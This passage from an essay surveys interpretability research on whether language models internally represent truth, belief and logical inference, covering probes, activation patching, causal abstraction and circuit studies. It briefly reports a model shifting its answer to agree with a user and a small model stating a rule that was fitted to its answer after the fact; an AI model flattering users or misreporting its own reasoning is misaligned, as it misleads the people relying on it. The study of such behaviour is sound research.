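Something similar happens in the early layers of a real model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026) trained a separate probe at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on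 new ones, but between layers 4 and 10 they scored close to 0 on negated statements.

In the middle layers the same kind of probe sorted both correctly. At layer 7, the direction that "not" reverses explained about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33 per cent, and in later layers the general direction explained the larger share. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing.

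The early direction may still be related to logic. To evaluate "Paris is not in Australia", a system could first compute whether "Paris is in Australia" is true and then reverse the answer, which would fit the order of the layers. That order also fits a simpler account, in which the early layers encode that "Paris" often appears near "France". Azaria and Mitchell found that their own probes' outputs correlated with word frequency and sentence length. Testing statements such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which is false although its words often appear together, would help to distinguish the two accounts.

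In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dispute Herrmann and Levinstein's criticism of probes and attribute the probes' failures to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes beat chance on no topics for Llama-2-7B, on four for Llama-3.1-8B and on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Beating chance is a weak test, and the layer-by-layer results suggest that some failures may come from probing a model at the wrong layer. But it would be a mistake to generalise from Llama 2's failures to stronger models.

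Bao and colleagues also tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. On statements about animals, four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on this version and 1.0 on the trained model. So the probes were reading something the model had learned. That might have been which words go together, since a model with random weights hasn't learned that either.

### Four standards for belief

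Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for treating an internal representation as something like a belief, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: it is mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it is roughly consistent, works for logical combinations of statements, and doesn't change when someone rephrases a statement.
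- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works across subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it in deciding what to output.

Uniformity and use resemble two of the conditions for embodying a rationale, generality and causal role respectively. Accuracy is less relevant, because someone can reason well from false premises. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring beliefs to be reasonable instead of accurate, but decided that reasonableness is harder to test and that true beliefs do more to explain a model's success. Their choice is sensible when the aim is to find beliefs.

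They also point out that many properties coincide with truth in any usable set of statements, including "most Westerners believe it". Negation won't separate these two properties, because people who accept that Paris is in France reject its negation. Conjunction could in principle, because if 60 per cent of people accept one claim and 60 per cent accept another, as few as 20 per cent may accept both. Experimenters rarely use claims that divide people this way, since they need statements whose truth is beyond dispute.

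The evidence for uniformity is better than the early failures suggested. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on five kinds of statement: definitions, facts about the world, facts within fiction, ethical judgements and truths of logic. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind separated true from false statements well in the other four. However, the probes scored about 0.55, close to guessing, at detecting when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

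A probe trained on every kind of data together did well on all of it, and Ying and colleagues take this as evidence that all the kinds share one direction. But that direction could be a sum of several. If a model recorded the truth of statements about cities in one unit and of statements about chemistry in another, the direction (1, 1) could separate true statements from false ones in both subjects, even though the model represented truth separately for each. A probe that is trained on one subject and works on another is therefore better evidence of a shared direction than a probe trained on both. *From Directions to Cones* (2025) drops the assumption of a single direction and looks for a cone, which consists of a set of perpendicular directions and all their combinations with non-negative weights.

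The data of Ying and colleagues included the logical statement "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". A model can classify this as true because the textbooks it was trained on contain it. Carroll's Tortoise also accepted statements of this kind but didn't draw the conclusion.

The truth direction also depends on how the prompt is worded. When Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before simple statements about cities, the direction turned by almost 90 degrees. An experimenter who fixes an interpretation in advance therefore has to fix it for a particular kind of prompt, or it may fail for reasons unrelated to logic.

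### "And", "or" and "exactly two"

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on single statements could sort pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or". In Llama-3.1-8B, all four kinds of probe beat chance on both, but did noticeably worse with "or" on three of the topics.

This is weaker evidence of logical structure than it seems. Suppose a probe scores each sentence by counting its true parts. With "and", true sentences score 2 and false ones score 0 or 1. With "or", true sentences score 1 or 2 and false ones score 0. Within each set, every true sentence outscores every false one, so the probe gets a perfect AUROC on both. But it gives a score of 1 to both "Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Spain", which is false, and "Paris is in France or Dortmund is in Spain", which is true. A better test would mix the two sets and keep only sentences with exactly one true part, where counting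 would be no better than guessing.

Counting true parts would also fail on some of the statements Poulis and colleagues used, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", which a third German city would make false. In layer 25 of the Llama model, probes trained on single statements worked well on conjunctions but much less well on lists of five cities. Training on lists of two cities didn't help. "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" means the same as a conjunction, and a probe trained on such statements scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the layer partly encoded the information, but in a different direction.

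The results for arithmetic were also mixed. A probe trained on equations with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, transferred surprisingly well to the simple statements about cities, with an average score of 0.96. But it did much worse on equations with two operations, and worse still on those with three. Poulis and colleagues think truth directions break down when a model has to compute and store intermediate results. They acknowledge that the harder statements were also longer, and that the model might encode their truth in a way a linear probe can't find.

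### Does a premise support its conclusion?

All these probes test one sentence at a time. Schouten and colleagues put premises in front of a sentence to see whether its position moved as it should. Some of their examples came from school science questions, such as whether New York's shortest day falls in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is in winter there. Together they support the answer "December" and count against "June".

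In Llama-2-7B, a probe trained only on questions without premises gave answers an average probability of about 0.50 when there were no premises. Adding premises raised this to 0.78 for answers they supported and lowered it to 0.24 for answers they contradicted, even though the probe had not been trained to respond to premises. A probe trained with premises shifted further, to 0.92 and 0.10.

Schouten and colleagues then replaced the premises with irrelevant ones. For the probe trained without premises, these changed the probability of an individual answer by about 90 per cent as much as the relevant premises had, and strings of random characters changed it slightly more than the relevant premises had. Much of the change in any one case may therefore have nothing to do with logic, though these figures ignore the direction of the change and so don't show that nonsense supports the right answers.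 For the probe trained with premises, the irrelevant premises still changed the probability more than half as much as the relevant ones.

Calling a premise incorrect should remove its support for other sentences. In another set of examples, about pictures, "Four children are playing in some water" supports "The children are wet". One of the probes trained without premises gave supported sentences a probability of 0.67 when the prompt called the premise correct and 0.71 when it called it incorrect. Something other than the premise's stated truth must have affected these probabilities. One possible cause is a known flaw in the picture data, which often lets a classifier guess the relation between two sentences from the second one alone. On the science questions, calling the premises incorrect did reduce their effect.

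In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured conditional beliefs directly in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion weights. They trained a probe to classify sentences of the form "Given x, P" as true, false or neither. In the logic they adopt, such a sentence is neither true nor false if x is false, and otherwise has the same value as P.

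They then checked whether the probabilities for x, for P and for "Given x, P" could all come from one distribution over the possible cases. Exact agreement was uncommon, but small changes to the probabilities were usually enough to produce it. The median root-mean-square change ranged from 0.015 to 0.062 across the three subjects they studied.

A model could pass this test without connecting x to P. Suppose the probe gives x, P and "Given x, P" the same probabilities of 0.9 for true, 0.05 for false and 0.05 for neither. One distribution can produce all of these, so they are exactly coherent. The test compares only the numbers for each pair, not what the sentences mean, so the model would still pass with these numbers if x were "Oslo is in Sweden" and P were "Oslo is in Norway", which can't both be true.

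The training labels have a related limitation. Under this logic, "Given that Oslo is in Norway, Paris is in France" counts as true, although Oslo's location is no reason to believe that Paris is in France. A probe could therefore learn to classify conditionals from the truth of their parts, without detecting whether one part supports the other.

Dies and colleagues mainly measure something else, the stability of a model's beliefs. Adapting a proposal by Leitgeb, they calculate, for each claim a model believes, the share of other claims it doesn't reject that leave the belief standing when they are assumed. In a typical model, this share averaged 0.88 for claims about the locations of cities and 0.71 for claims about the medical uses of drugs. They also challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more in 83.3 per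 cent of the combinations of model and subject. So the conditional probabilities predict something about behaviour, but it is less clear that they do so because of logical relations. An obscure claim might be both easier to dislodge and harder for a probe to read in a longer sentence.

### Categories at right angles

The step from "Tux is a penguin" to "Tux is a bird" depends on a fact about categories, which a model might represent in its vectors for words. According to *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Park and colleagues (2025) found that levels of a hierarchy, such as "animal" and "dog", correspond to directions at right angles, and that sets of alternative categories form the corners of simple shapes such as triangles.

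Right angles might appear because of how a language model predicts the next word. It multiplies its final activation pattern by each word's output vector, number by number, and adds up the results to get that word's score. The odds of one word against another depend on the difference between their scores. Suppose the vectors are (2, 1) for "dog", (2, −1) for "robin" and (0, 0) for "car". Adding (1, 0) to the activation pattern raises the scores of "dog" and "robin" by 2 each and leaves "car" at 0. The odds of each animal against "car" rise by a factor of about 7.4, but the odds of "dog" against "robin" stay the same.

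They stay the same because (1, 0) is at right angles to the difference between "dog" and "robin", which is (0, 2). A direction that makes all animals more likely without favouring any kind of animal must be at right angles to every such difference, including the step from animals in general to birds in particular. This assumes that the model has such a direction, which still has to be found by experiment.

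However, right angles are easy to find in large spaces even where there is no real hierarchy. For example, four animal words could have the vectors (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), with the first two naming birds. The average for birds is then (½, ½, 0, 0) and the average for animals is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). The step from animals to birds is (¼, ¼, −¼, −¼), which is at right angles to the animal average. But the result would be the same if the four words were unrelated, such as "robin", "Tuesday", "gravel" and "seven". In a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly chosen vectors are nearly at right angles, so nested groups of unrelated words would behave in much the same way.

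This calculation doesn't refute Park and colleagues, because they used a more elaborate method than averaging and a specially chosen way of measuring angles. But it does mean that real categories must be compared with invented ones of the same sizes before the right angles count as evidence. Their result also concerns fixed word vectors. Even if those vectors reflect the fact that penguins are birds, a model that reads "Tux is a penguin" may not use that fact to conclude that Tux is a bird.

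### Arguments as paths

Zhou and colleagues studied whole arguments. They used GPT-5 to write 30 logical templates of between eight and 16 steps, then to rewrite each one for 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. This gave 2,430 sequences, so the same chain of inferences might be about the weather in one sequence and network security in another. They fed each sequence into a model, averaged the final layer's activity patterns over the words in each step, and treated the averages as points on a path.

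Two paths can pass through different points and still make the same moves. A path from (0, 0) to (1, 0) to (1, 1) and a path from (5, 5) to (6, 5) to (6, 6) both go one unit right and then one unit up. Zhou and colleagues therefore compared the positions of the points, the changes between successive points, and the curvature of the paths. They calculated curvature from the circle through each set of three successive points, where a smaller circle means a sharper turn.

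The table gives the average similarities for Qwen3 0.6B. The last row is from a control in which the model received the steps in shuffled order.

| Sequences compared | Positions | Changes | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same logical template | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Same topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Same language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Same template, shuffled | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The positions depend mainly on language, but the changes and the curvature are most similar when two sequences share a template. Five other models, the largest with 8 billion weights, gave similar results. The changes are only modestly similar, at 0.17 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The curvature figures are correlations, so they aren't on the same scale.

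Shared vocabulary can't easily explain the similarity, because the templates keep it across topics and languages. The shuffled control also rules out the possibility that the same steps would produce the similarity in any order. But shuffling disrupts much more than logic. Two versions of a template probably place their "if" sentences, suppositions and conclusions at the same points, and may have long and short steps at the same points too. After shuffling, a conditional in one version may line up with a conclusion in another, so the similarity would disappear even if the model represented only the type of each sentence.

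A stricter control would compare valid arguments with invalid ones that look almost the same. "If it rains, the match is off; it rains; so the match is off" is valid. "If it rains, the match is off; the match is off; so it rains" is invalid, though it has the same kinds of sentence in the same order. If the two produced equally similar paths, the paths would reflect an argument's layout more than its logic. Zhou and colleagues say that their results challenge the view that language models only imitate the surface of language. The results do suggest that the models represent something more abstract than vocabulary, but the study doesn't examine how the paths relate to the accuracy of a model's answers. It therefore doesn't test whether the paths can be in error or whether they play a causal role.

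### Units that rule out possibilities

Researchers can interpret individual units much more precisely in small networks. Belfiore, Bennequin and Giraud (2021), in *Logical Information Cells I*, trained networks to decide whether an eye, a hand or both had pointed at something. The inputs varied with what moved and with the angle of the movement.

After training, some hidden units had almost the same activity for a particular pointer, whatever the angle. Suppose one unit is always at 1 when the eye points alone, and another is always at 1 when the hand points alone. If the first is at 0.3 and the second at −0.6, neither pointed alone, so both must have pointed. This is a valid argument by elimination, and it doesn't require any unit to contain a sentence. In networks with a second hidden layer, many units corresponded to more complex statements, such as "the eye pointed, either alone or with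 the hand". Few of these units could determine the answer alone, but groups of them could, and the answers that followed logically from their activity were always correct.

Belfiore and colleagues did the deducing themselves, and they note that the results depend partly on which propositions they chose to look for. In a second task, they also checked the weights of groups of three units whose activity was enough to settle every case. Applying those weights to the units' logical values gave the correct classifications, which is some evidence that the network combines the units as the argument requires.

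The second task was to say whether coloured bars were separate, partly overlapping or one inside the other. The inputs contained no words, so wording can't explain the results, and frequency doesn't seem to either. Separate and partly overlapping bars were the most common inputs, yet most of the units served to rule out separation or inclusion. The networks also learned to compare the bars' lengths without being explicitly trained to, which is relevant because a longer bar can't fit inside a shorter one.

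Only the networks with three hidden layers developed clear logical units for this task. Those with two used something like Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into waves of different lengths. The error rate was about 1 per cent with a single hidden layer and stayed there as the researchers added more. Like the two adders, these networks gave equally good answers in quite different ways.

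## Do these relations cause a model's conclusions?

Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's language models, can continue a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. Its activations contain a readable representation of the passage's language. To test whether this representation keeps the continuation in Spanish, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, changed it to "French" and left the passage alone. The model still continued in Spanish. But when they asked it to name the language, it answered "French", and when they asked for a famous author in that language, its answer changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo.

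Across eight passages, the sign was about equally readable in every task, but it affected the answer in only some tasks. A probe could not have revealed this difference, because it shows only what an observer can work out from a pattern.

An experimenter can test whether a state is idle by running a network on one problem, replacing an intermediate state with the corresponding state from another problem, and letting the network finish. Researchers call this an interchange intervention, or activation patching. The replacement is a state that the network produces in ordinary operation, unlike the extreme changes that altered the answers of digit recognisers. The experimenter can also use logic to predict a particular new answer, just as one can use arithmetic to predict 874 when 64 replaces 54 in multiplying 27 by 32.

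### Same or different?

Sameness can hold between objects of any kind, so it is a good test of whether a network can learn an abstract relation. The psychologist Gary Marcus argued in 2001 that standard networks could not learn it in a general way. In *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020), Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues found that he was right about some ways of encoding the objects but not others.

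Suppose every object has its own input unit, which is on only for that object. If an object never appears in training, its unit is never on, so the weights from that unit keep their random starting values and the network's answers about the object are unpredictable. Geiger and colleagues avoided this by representing each object as a list of random numbers, so every object uses all the input units.

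With this encoding, a network can detect sameness by subtraction. For each position in the two lists, one hidden unit subtracts the second list's number from the first list's, and another does the reverse. A unit outputs 0 if its result would be negative. For the pair (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.8), all four units output 0. For (0.3, 0.8) and (0.3, 0.6), one unit outputs 0.2. Any two objects are the same only if the outputs add up to 0.

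Training isn't guaranteed to find this solution, so Geiger and colleagues trained networks on pairs of objects and tested them on objects that had never appeared in training. The networks did better than chance almost immediately, but needed more than 1,000 examples to become nearly perfect. Other networks learned to produce sequences of the form ABA from correct examples alone. A network trained only to judge whether two objects match could also help, without further training, with the harder problem of judging whether two pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or both contain different ones.

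These results rule out a lookup table of training pairs, but several algorithms give the same answers. The results therefore don't show that the networks subtract one list from the other, or that a network trained on the harder problem judges each pair before comparing the two judgements.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes the workings of a more complicated system. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use it to explain what it takes for a brain or a network to carry out a computation. The experimenter says which parts of the network correspond to which steps of the algorithm, then intervenes on both. The algorithm fits if, for every intervention in a chosen set,

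translation of (the network's state after the intervention) = the algorithm's state after the matching intervention

For the harder equality problem, the algorithm might decide whether each pair matches, then whether the two results agree. A network simplified from one that Geiger, Harding and Icard describe can do this when every object is 0 or 1. Each pair has two hidden units that measure differences, as above. The network answers "yes" if the first pair's units have the same total as the second pair's.

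| Run | First pair | Second pair | First pair's units | Second pair's units | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | no |
| Problem 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | no |
| Problem 1 with the first pair's units from problem 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | yes |

In the last run, the first pair still matches, but its units have the values for a pair that doesn't match. The second pair doesn't match either, so the two verdicts agree and the answer should be "yes". The network has combined a verdict from one problem with a verdict from the other, as the algorithm would. It can't have copied this answer from problem 2, where the answer was "no".

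In a trained network, nobody knows in advance which units to replace, and a verdict may be spread across many of them. Distributed alignment search looks for suitable directions in activation space instead. It rotates the axes of the space until exchanging the components along some of the new axes has the effect that the algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) reports a translation of this general kind for a network trained on the harder equality problem.

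Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, repeated the experiment on a network with three layers. They scored each match by the share of exchanges after which the network gave the algorithm's answer. When the algorithm included a verdict on each pair, the score fell substantially in the third layer if the mapping could only rotate the space, but it was almost perfect in every layer if the mapping could also bend and stretch the space. The drop is therefore not enough to conclude that the network had combined the verdicts by the third layer.

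### When the mapping does the work

Sutter and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they argue are reasonable, a sufficiently flexible mapping can match any network to any algorithm for the task the network performs. These assumptions include that different inputs always produce different patterns in every layer, and that every layer has some pattern that leads to each possible output.

Under the first assumption, a pattern identifies the entire input, even if the network doesn't use most of that information. A mapping can therefore recover the inputs to both problems, compute what the algorithm would answer after the exchange, and choose a pattern that makes the network give that answer. The experimenter then observes exactly the right change, even though the mapping computed the answer. Interventions alone don't answer this version of Putnam's objection about the stone.

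The problem also arises in experiments. Sutter and colleagues studied sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out whether the giver is the first or second person mentioned, then names the other one. With a flexible mapping, this algorithm matched language models with random weights almost perfectly, even though they had learned nothing. It also partly matched two trained models that were too small to learn the task.

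Sutter and colleagues did expose these mappings with one test, in which a mapping trained on some names scored low on others. Requiring a mapping to generalize across contents therefore helps expose mappings that interventions alone can't.

Restricting the mapping to rotations also helps. In a model with 410 million weights, the score for rotations rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy during training. But rotations sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have learned part of the task too. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a mapping should be. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who fits and tests a mapping on the same kind of problem, but less serious if the mapping comes from somewhere else.

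### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The answer, Austin, depends on a fact the sentence doesn't mention, that Dallas is in Texas. They trained extra networks to break the model's activity into features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and estimated how strongly each feature affected the others. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to favour "Austin".

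They then replaced the Texas features with California features, and the model answered "Sacramento", which would be right if Dallas were in California. If the features had merely accompanied the answer, replacing them would not have changed it.

The tracing also showed a more direct path from Dallas to Austin that did not go through the model's representation of Texas. The model apparently combined a two-step inference with something closer to a stored association between the two cities. Even a single answer may therefore depend on both reasoning and lookup, so it can be a mistake to ask which one produced it.

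### Replacing a spider with an ant

Gurnee and colleagues tested many more unspoken steps, using a method they call the Jacobian lens. It assigns each word or word piece in the model's vocabulary a direction in activation space at each layer. To find the direction for "spider", they calculate how small changes to a layer's activation pattern affect the model's tendency to produce "spider", immediately or later in the text. They average these effects over 1,000 ordinary passages, so the direction doesn't depend on any one use of the word.

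One prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the pattern's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions. For example, components of 3 for "spider" and 0.5 for "ant" would become 0.5 and 3, and the rest of the pattern would stay the same. The swap changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6.

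They repeated this on 50 prompts that need an unstated step. The answer required by the new step became the model's top-ranked answer in 54 per cent of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Sutter's objection has little force here because nobody fitted the directions to these prompts or their answers.

The direction for "ant" might already contain a little of "6", so that the exchange would supply the answer instead of the premise. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers' own directions and compared the layers at which each exchange worked. Exchanging the middle step, the animal, took effect about 17 per cent earlier, as expected if the model used the animal to work out the number of legs.

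A single state can also be used in many inferences. Swapping "France" for "China" in the same way changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. This is the kind of shared cause that Davies required. But across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when Gurnee and colleagues doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. The model may handle small numbers differently, or the directions for number words may not match the states it uses to calculate.

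Larger calculations leave readable steps. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49, in successively later layers. These steps resemble the partial products in school multiplication, which are both causes of the answer and reasons for it. Gurnee and colleagues report that, in activation patching, the steps had their effects at the same depths where the lens showed them.

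### How much of a readable state does any work?

In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues found each unspoken step without using the lens. They averaged the patterns from several prompts that implied the same step, such as different descriptions of China, and subtracted the average across all steps. Marks and Tegmark found a truth direction in a similar way. Gurnee and colleagues then split the result into a part made from up to 25 of the lens's directions and a remainder.

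| What they exchanged | Share of 90 prompts on which the answer changed as required |
|---|---|
| The lens's direction for the word | 60% |
| The part made from the lens's directions | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the relevant lens directions held fixed | 6% |

The part made from the lens's directions accounted for only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in the averaged patterns, but most of the effect on the answer. The rest affected the answer mainly by changing activity along those directions in later layers. An ordinary probe for "China" might therefore mostly detect activity that doesn't contribute to this inference, even if it classified every prompt correctly. The same could be true of the truth directions found in other models.

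Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active lens directions at every word, except directions for words the model was about to produce. Doing this across a wide range of layers reduced accuracy on the two-step questions almost to zero, but hardly affected performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions or sentiment judgements. It also hurt performance on mathematical problems less when the model wrote out its steps, presumably because the written steps held results that activation patterns would otherwise have had to hold.

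So these models contain states that stand for considerations and help produce the conclusions those considerations support. But the inferences are simple. Most apply a remembered fact to something the model has just identified, and few involve negation, conditionals or conflicting evidence. The company that makes the models also ran the experiments, and the models' weights are not public, although other researchers can use the lens on open models.

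A defender of the classical view might add that states tied to words resemble symbols. They do in one respect, because a state for "China" can replace one for "France" and play the same role in many inferences. But a sum of word directions loses word order, as does Gärdenfors's way of combining premises. Other activity could record the order, in a sentence-like format or some other. The lens was also designed to find states connected with words, so its success doesn't show that the model reasons only with such states.

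### Circuits for logic problems

Facts about spiders and capitals are in a model's training data, but the model can rely less on memory to solve logic problems about arbitrary letters. For example, suppose C is true if A or B is true, and E is true if D is true. A and D are true, and B is false. Is C true? The solver has to find the rule about C, ignore the one about E, and then check A and B.

Guan Zhe Hong and colleagues studied problems like this in *A Implies B*, using Mistral-7B and two Gemma 2 models. They exchanged activations between problems to find which attention heads mattered. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information between places in the text. They found a small circuit with four kinds of head. One kind locates the relevant rule, another passes on information about it, a third processes the facts, and a fourth produces the answer. The three models had similar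 but not identical circuits.

This is closer to inference than recalling a capital is, because the correct answer depends on how the rule and the facts fit together. The heads also work with whichever letters the problem contains. But the problems were minimal and had a fixed layout. A circuit that finds the right rule among two might fail on a longer argument or a rule in unfamiliar wording. Researchers would have to test the heads on such problems before concluding that they carry out a general rule of inference.

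Asking a model which rule it followed is a poor substitute for this work. *Compositional Representations of Logic in Large Language Models* (2025), an unfinished draft, describes a small Llama model that classified coloured shapes and then stated the rule behind its classification. In tests with two rules, activation patching changed the classification without ever changing the stated rule. But when the experimenters changed the model's written answer (for example, from "False" to "True"), the stated rule changed about 90 per cent of the time. This suggests the model fitted the rule to its answer afterwards. The evidence is preliminary, and the draft suggests the model was too small to do both tasks reliably.

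### Rules supplied from outside

Some systems apply logical rules to activations directly. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, describe one that works in three stages:

1. It uses a sparse autoencoder to identify features that correspond to concepts.
2. While the language model processes a text, it treats a concept as present if the concept's score is above a threshold.
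3. It applies rules written by the user to the concepts that are present, and can change the model's activations to match the conclusions.

For example, the features might include "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA" but not "Golden Gate Bridge". A user can add the rule that if all three are present, the Golden Gate Bridge is too. If "bridge" has a score of 0.9 and a threshold of 0.4, its strength in the calculation is 0.5. A concept with a score below its threshold has a strength of 0.

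Helff and colleagues tested the system on chains of deductions (PrOntoQA), logic problems in more natural language (ProverQA), indirect descriptions of concepts (Rail2Country, a test they created) and unsafe content (BeaverTails). They report that it substantially outperformed the comparison systems on all four. On PrOntoQA, its performance did not decline as the problems required more steps.

That result is impressive engineering, but the long deductions come from the user-written rules. If a user mistakenly wrote that every bridge in the USA is the Golden Gate Bridge, the system would apply that rule too. The experiments show that activations carry information definite enough to apply logical rules to, and that the conclusions can influence a model's output, but they are not evidence that the model already had the rules.

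An experimenter could look for such evidence by turning off the external rules. If the model itself combines "bridge" with a city to identify a landmark, replacing "San Francisco" with "Sydney" should make it more likely to name the Sydney Harbour Bridge.

### Valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions

A valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, as in "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly". An invalid argument can have a true conclusion, as in "All birds have feathers; penguins have feathers; so penguins are birds". Someone judging validity should accept the first argument and reject the second, whatever they know about penguins.

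People and language models often get such cases wrong. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning* (2022), Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues found that models reasoned more accurately when the content of a problem supported the logically correct answer. A model could make these errors because it has no grasp of validity and judges only whether the conclusion sounds right, or because it detects validity but gives too much weight to plausibility.

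Suppose two models score arguments and accept those with a positive score. Validity is 1 for a valid argument, plausibility is 1 for a believable conclusion, and each is −1 otherwise. Model A's score is validity plus twice plausibility, while model B's is just twice plausibility.

| Argument | Model A | Model B | Both models' verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 3 | 2 | accept (right) |
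| Valid, unbelievable | −1 | −2 | reject (wrong) |
| Invalid, believable | 1 | 2 | accept (wrong) |
| Invalid, unbelievable | −3 | −2 | reject (right) |

The two models give the same verdict on every argument, so their accuracy doesn't distinguish them. Only model A has a state that tracks validity and affects its score. Arguments about invented words would reveal the difference, because when plausibility is 0, model A gets every argument right and model B performs at chance. An intervention that removed plausibility from ordinary arguments would have the same result.

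Leonardo Bertolazzi and colleagues carried out interventions of this kind in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025). They found closely aligned directions for validity and plausibility in the models' activations. Pushing activations along the plausibility direction changed the models' judgements of validity, and vice versa. In models where the two directions were more closely aligned, the plausibility of the content had a larger effect on judgements of validity. They then constructed vectors to separate validity from plausibility, which reduced this effect and made the models more accurate.

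That improvement is hard to explain if the models were like model B. A correction that doesn't depend on whether an argument is valid can't supply information about validity, so the models must already have had some. At least part of the problem in those models was therefore that they followed a rationale imperfectly. But "validity" in these experiments is a label the researchers gave to a direction, and the direction might track something narrower, such as which familiar forms of argument are valid. Testing the direction on forms that weren't used to find it would help show whether it does. Newer models may also be less affected by content, so the size of the effect in 2022 or 2025 is a poor guide to its size now.

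## What can we claim when we explain a trained network?

In *Natural Deduction in Connectionist Systems* (1994), the philosopher William Bechtel described a small network that learned to write proofs. Given the premises, the conclusion and the lines completed so far, it had to produce the next line. In one kind of problem, the premises are "A or B", "if B then C" and "not A", and the conclusion is "C or D". A correct proof adds B, then C, then "C or D". Bechtel trained the network on 756 proofs and tested it on 252 others, which followed the same patterns but assigned the letters differently. It got 767 of the 936 steps right, or 82 per cent.

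Suppose the network correctly writes B as the first step. Someone explaining this answer might make any of three claims:

- The premises warrant the answer.
- Training favoured this network because answers of this kind were warranted.
- The network gave the answer because of the premises that warrant it.

We can tell whether the premises warrant B by logic alone, without examining the network. "A or B" is true in three of the four combinations of truth and falsity for A and B. A is false in only one of those three, and in that one B is true. The premises would warrant B just as well if the network had picked a letter at random.

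The claim about training requires evidence about what training rewarded. Bechtel chose each target by following the rules of logic, and backpropagation adjusted the weights to bring the outputs closer to them, so the claim is true of his network. It is harder to establish for a language model, which learns from text that contains bad arguments as well as good ones. Even the official answers to MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, have an error rate of about 6.7 per cent, according to a figure cited in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Training a model to match those answers would reward it for being wrong on about one question in 15.

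Both claims can be true of a network that ignores a premise on which its conclusion depends. John Nolt, commenting on Bechtel's work, raised this problem for an early version of the network, which had only six patterns of proof and always received the premises in the same order. Nolt found three principles that would complete these proofs from the positions of the statements, without any logic. In four of the six patterns, for example, copying the second half of the first premise gives the correct first step. A network that did this would get B from "A or B", and training would have favoured that answer because B was warranted. But "not A" would have had no effect on the answer, even though B doesn't follow without it.

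Bechtel responded by adding eight patterns and presenting the premises in three different orders, which defeats any method that always copies from the first premise. But another shortcut still works, because every step that uses an "or" statement in his patterns concludes the second half of it. The network therefore never had to detect which half another line denied. A better test would replace "not A" with "not B". The first step should then be A, but a network that used the shortcut would still write B.

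Bechtel thought the network was probably obeying logic, partly because it got 198 of 252 steps right in proofs with new patterns. Its errors suggest it had learned something narrower. In four of the patterns, the correct first step was D for two assignments of letters. The network got this step right in all eight proofs that gave the second premise first, but wrong in 14 of the 16 that used the other two orders. The order of the premises doesn't affect what follows from them, so something other than the logical relation must have affected these answers.

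### Logging beliefs and goals

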